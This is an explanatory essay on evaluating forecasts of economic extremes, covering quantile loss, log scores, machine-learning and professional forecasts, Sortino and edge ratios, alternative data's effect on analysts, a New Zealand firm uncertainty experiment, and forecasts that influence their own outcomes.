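The probabilities in a forecast should match how often the events happen, which is called calibration. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to calculate the probability that each forecast gave to values below the actual outcome. Over many forecasts, 10 percent of these probabilities should be below 0.1, half below 0.5, and so on.

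The check is weak for rare outcomes. In 50 quarters, growth should fall below a correct 5 percent cut-off two or three times on average. But if the quarters are independent, there is an 8 percent chance that it never does and a 10 percent chance that it does five times or more. Calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful, because a forecaster who gives the same historical range every quarter may be well calibrated without helping anyone.

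Economists can use the same unequal penalty, called the quantile loss, to train a model to forecast cut-offs and to score those forecasts afterwards. Forecasts score better when they are both calibrated and narrow.

The quantile loss at the 90 percent cut-off is one tenth of the shop's cost, so the cost falls in proportion to the loss. For bad outcomes, economists often use the 5 percent cut-off of GDP growth, called "growth-at-risk", as *Words Matter* (2025) does.

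Another measure, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes overconfidence severely. Suppose two forecasters both predict 2 percent growth, one with a standard deviation of 1 point and the other with 2. If growth is exactly 2 percent, the more confident forecaster scores 0.7 higher. If growth is −3 percent, she scores 8.7 lower, and would need about 13 quarters of exactly correct forecasts to make up the difference.

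### Do machines forecast bad outcomes better?

The evidence is mixed, and simple methods do well. Chi and colleagues' restricted neural network beat a constant benchmark by 17 percent in forecasting the worst months for unemployment. But *Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) reports that a quantile regression with penalized coefficients does as well as such networks on the same data.

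*Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) tests another fairly simple approach, a factor model that forecasts the extremes of 116 US series. The model was competitive with quantile regressions overall and clearly more accurate for inflation. Its upper cut-offs for inflation a year ahead were acceptably calibrated for 17 of 24 price series, but its upper range for financial series three months ahead was somewhat too wide. The out-of-sample test ran from 2007 to 2019, so it leaves out the pandemic and the inflation surge, when good forecasts of extremes would have been especially useful.

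Ortiz and Rodrigo tested whether the Federal Reserve's minutes improve forecasts. Their benchmark was the penalized quantile regression on 123 US series, which they used to forecast 19 quantiles of average growth over the next four quarters. They then added an index of disagreement among policymakers that shows in the minutes but not in the vote. This lowered the quantile loss by 4.1 percent overall and by 5.6 percent in the middle of the distribution. The committee's stated balance of risks did not improve the forecasts.

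The index mostly helps to predict growth itself rather than how low growth could fall. When hidden disagreement was high, growth tended to be higher than the public data implied. The index improved forecasts of the lower range of growth only when the benchmark also included a measure of financial conditions, and then at the 20 and 25 percent cut-offs but not the 5 percent one.

This is a better result than Arunkumar and colleagues got from scoring the tone of similar documents. Ortiz and Rodrigo also fixed their measures and tests in dated records before making any forecasts. But the 70 forecasts overlap and cover fewer than 18 separate years. Of two other measures of disagreement, one didn't reproduce the result and the other lost most of its gain when they re-tuned the benchmark.

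A model can forecast the central value well and the range around it badly. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, scores several models, including Amazon's neural network DeepAR, on five US variables. For GDP growth a year ahead, from 2007 to 2022 excluding 2020, DeepAR's RMSE was 1 percent below the benchmark autoregression's. But its log score was 4.3 points worse than that of an autoregression with changing volatility, which means DeepAR typically gave the actual outcome about one seventy-fifth of the probability density that this autoregression did.

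The best density forecasts on average came from a "hemisphere" neural network, which has one part for the forecast and another for its uncertainty. It can widen its range when leading indicators look worrying, while standard volatility models widen theirs only after large errors. For GDP growth a year ahead, it gave the actual outcome about 1.75 times as much density as the autoregression did, but it did worse than the autoregression for housing starts a year ahead. Goulet Coulombe helped develop the network, so an independent test would be useful.

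### Average gains and large failures

Someone who uses a forecast every quarter may prefer a smaller average gain to a larger one with occasional disasters. Goulet Coulombe measures this by treating a forecast like an investment. Its "return" in each period is the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss,

rₜ = L(benchmark)ₜ − L(model)ₜ,

where the loss is usually the squared error. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by its standard deviation. The Sortino ratio divides it by a measure of the bad periods only,

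√[(1/T) Σ min(rₜ, 0)²].

Suppose one model's returns over four quarters are 2, 1, −1 and 2, and another's are 8, 3, −6 and −1. Both average 1. The Sortino ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for the first and 1/3.04 = 0.33 for the second. Maximum drawdown, the largest cumulative loss from an earlier peak, is 1 for the first and 7 for the second.

The next table applies this to US forecasts from 2007 to 2019. The first number in each cell is the percentage reduction in mean squared error relative to an autoregression, and the second is the Sortino ratio. TabPFN is a model pretrained entirely on artificial data tables.

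| Forecast | GDP, next quarter | GDP, four quarters ahead | Unemployment, next quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel ridge | 29 / 2.85 | 11 / 1.58 | −67 / −0.43 |
| Neural network | 21 / 1.09 | 10 / 0.44 | 11 / 0.33 |
| TabPFN | 20 / 1.18 | 16 / 1.28 | 29 / 1.89 |
| SPF | 19 / 1.80 | 14 / 1.97 | −14 / −0.20 |
| LGB+ | 17 / 1.11 | −9 / −0.54 | 55 / 7.73 |
| Random forest | 13 / 0.50 | 1 / 0.06 | 27 / 2.84 |

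For GDP one quarter ahead, the neural network had a slightly larger average gain than the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), but the SPF's bad quarters were much milder. Four quarters ahead, TabPFN had the larger gain, but the SPF again had the better Sortino ratio. Goulet Coulombe concludes that professional forecasters are hard to beat because they rarely fail badly, which probably reflects their judgment about unusual circumstances.

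That holds for GDP before the pandemic but not throughout the results. For next-quarter unemployment before the pandemic, the SPF had the second-worst drawdown of ten forecasts. From 2022 to early 2025, its squared error for next-quarter GDP was 45 percent above the autoregression's, compared with 12 percent for the random forest and 31 percent for the neural network. I trust the idea behind the ratios more than any particular ranking, because one or two bad quarters can determine a Sortino ratio and none of the next-quarter GDP gains before the pandemic was statistically significant.

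A forecast can also be worth keeping if it is occasionally much better than all the others. Goulet Coulombe's edge ratio measures this. It is the total margin by which a model beats its best competitor in the periods it wins, divided by its total shortfall in the periods it loses, and multiplied by the number of competitors. If all the models are equally good, the ratio is about 1. For next-quarter GDP, a factor model was no more accurate on average than the autoregression but had an edge ratio of 0.85, against 0.08 for the SPF. Four quarters ahead, the SPF's ratio was 1.10. It is difficult for a user to know beforehand when the factor model will be the most accurate.

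### More data for this year, less attention to later ones

Better data can also change what forecasters spend their time on. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard argue in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (2024) that sources such as parking-lot images and social media posts mostly concern a company's near future. They find that as such data spread, stock analysts' short-term earnings forecasts became more informative, while their long-term forecasts became less so.

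Their 2021 working paper explains this with an analyst who divides her effort between the two horizons. In a simplified version, she chooses short-term effort S and long-term effort L to maximize

4S + 4L − aS² − L² − SL.

Because of the last term, work on one horizon makes work on the other more tiring. If a = 1, she puts 1.33 units into each. If new data make short-term research easier, so that a = 0.75, she raises S to 2 and cuts L to 1. She is better off, but her long-term forecasts can get worse. This happens only if this year's earnings are little help in predicting later years' earnings, because otherwise the extra short-term research improves both forecasts.

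To test this, Dessaint and colleagues measured the share of the variation in actual earnings across each analyst's companies that was explained by her forecasts. This share, the R², averaged 80 percent for forecasts up to a year ahead and 31 percent for those more than four years ahead. It doesn't measure the size of her errors, because it ignores any bias that is the same for all her companies. An analyst who overestimates every company's earnings by the same amount can still have an R² of 100 percent.

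Between 1993 and 2017, as the number of data vendors grew, the R² of analysts' forecasts rose by 11.5 percentage points for horizons up to a year and fell by 20 points for horizons beyond four years. Many other things changed in those years, so the study also used the spread of StockTwits, a social network where investors discuss shares. StockTwits began in 2008 and grew faster for some companies than others. The study compared analysts whose companies attracted many users with analysts whose companies attracted few, before and after the network began.

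A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised R² by 0.5 to 0.7 points for forecasts up to a year ahead, made no difference between one and two years, and lowered it by 1.5 to 1.9 points beyond two years. The shift was stronger for analysts who covered more companies and for those whose companies had less persistent earnings, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the effects are small compared with the long-run trends, so StockTwits alone can't explain much of those trends.

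Foucault suggested in Asia Times that financial firms could separate their short-term and long-term research teams. The working paper is more cautious, because both teams would have to learn the same business, and this duplication can cost more than the separation saves.

These changes matter outside finance if managers care about their share price. In a follow-up study, Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard found that firms with long-term projects invest more when investors' long-term information improves, and that the same holds for short-term projects and short-term information. Better forecasts can also help some people at others' expense, as when short sellers used counts of cars in retailers' parking lots to profit from bad news while individual investors were buying.

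### What firms did when they became less uncertain

Uncertainty usually rises when the outlook gets worse, so its effect on firms' decisions is hard to isolate in ordinary data. *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Firm Decisions* (Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion, 2023) avoids this problem by using an experiment in New Zealand.

In 2021 they asked managers of about 4,000 firms for their plans and for the probabilities they gave to different growth rates. They then assigned the firms at random to four groups:

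- The first learned that professional forecasters expected growth of 4 percent on average.
- The second learned that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts was about 3.1 points.
- The third learned both.
- The fourth learned nothing.

The messages changed expected growth and uncertainty by different amounts, so the researchers could separate the effects of the two. Six months later, about half the firms reported what they had done.

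According to the 2022 working paper, the information cut the variance of firms' growth forecasts by about 4 on average, from about 5 in the group that didn't receive it. This is equivalent to a fall in the standard deviation from roughly 2.2 points to 1. Each unit of variance removed raised employment by 0.6 percent relative to the firm's plans, and prices and the capital stock by about 0.1 percent. The average effect on employment was therefore about 2.5 percent, or three quarters of a worker at a typical firm of 31 people. Less uncertain firms also sold more and were more likely to invest in new technology, but they spent less on advertising, and wages didn't change.

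Cutting an RMSE from 2.0 to 1.8 removes 0.76 units of variance. If firms' own uncertainty fell by as much, these estimates would imply about 0.5 percent more jobs. But the experiment told managers about existing forecasts rather than making forecasts more accurate, and this reduced their uncertainty far more than a typical gain from machine learning could. Many small firms may benefit more from hearing an ordinary consensus forecast than from improvements to forecasts they never see.

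The results show that the firms changed their decisions, but not that the decisions improved. A manager who hears only an average forecast may become too confident, and the group that heard only the average became the most confident. The effects are also far larger than earlier estimates for listed US companies. A two-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty lowered employment by 0.77 standard deviations in New Zealand, compared with 0.09 in the US study. Kumar and colleagues suggest that small firms may react more because they find it harder to borrow.

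### Forecasts that change what they predict

If a growth forecast leads firms to hire, publishing it can change growth. A central bank that reacts to a forecast can also change the outcome, and the forecast's measured accuracy is then a poor guide to how useful it was.

Suppose growth will be zero next year if the central bank does nothing, and the bank offsets three quarters of any gap between the published forecast and 2 percent:

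growth = 0.75 × (2 − forecast).

A forecaster who publishes zero sees growth of 1.5 percent and records an error of 1.5 points, although the warning was correct and led the bank to act. Another forecaster looks for a number that will be correct after the bank reacts, as Muth's farmers did with the price of their crop. Solving f = 0.75 × (2 − f) gives f = 0.86. This forecast has no error, but the bank responds less to it, and growth is only 0.86 percent. A ranking by RMSE would favor the second forecaster.

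The bank could avoid the problem by forecasting what would happen if it left its policy unchanged. But if it then changes its policy in response, nobody can check that forecast against the outcome.

A forecast that moves the outcome towards itself looks more accurate than it would have without that influence. In the laboratory market with positive feedback, a group that forecast a price of 50 got 50.5, an error of only half a point. If they had all expected 60, the price would have been 60. A widely believed forecast of weak growth could have the same effect if it leads firms to postpone hiring.

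Tests on past data can't capture any of this, because a forecast for 2008 made years later couldn't have influenced anyone in 2008. They show how well the model would have predicted an economy in which nobody acted on its forecasts. Once a central bank acts on them, the Lucas critique applies to the forecasting model too. If the bank eases every time the model predicts a recession, and the easing works, the predictions will look like false alarms. Refitted on those years, the model would learn that the warning signs are harmless and would stop predicting recessions when they appear.
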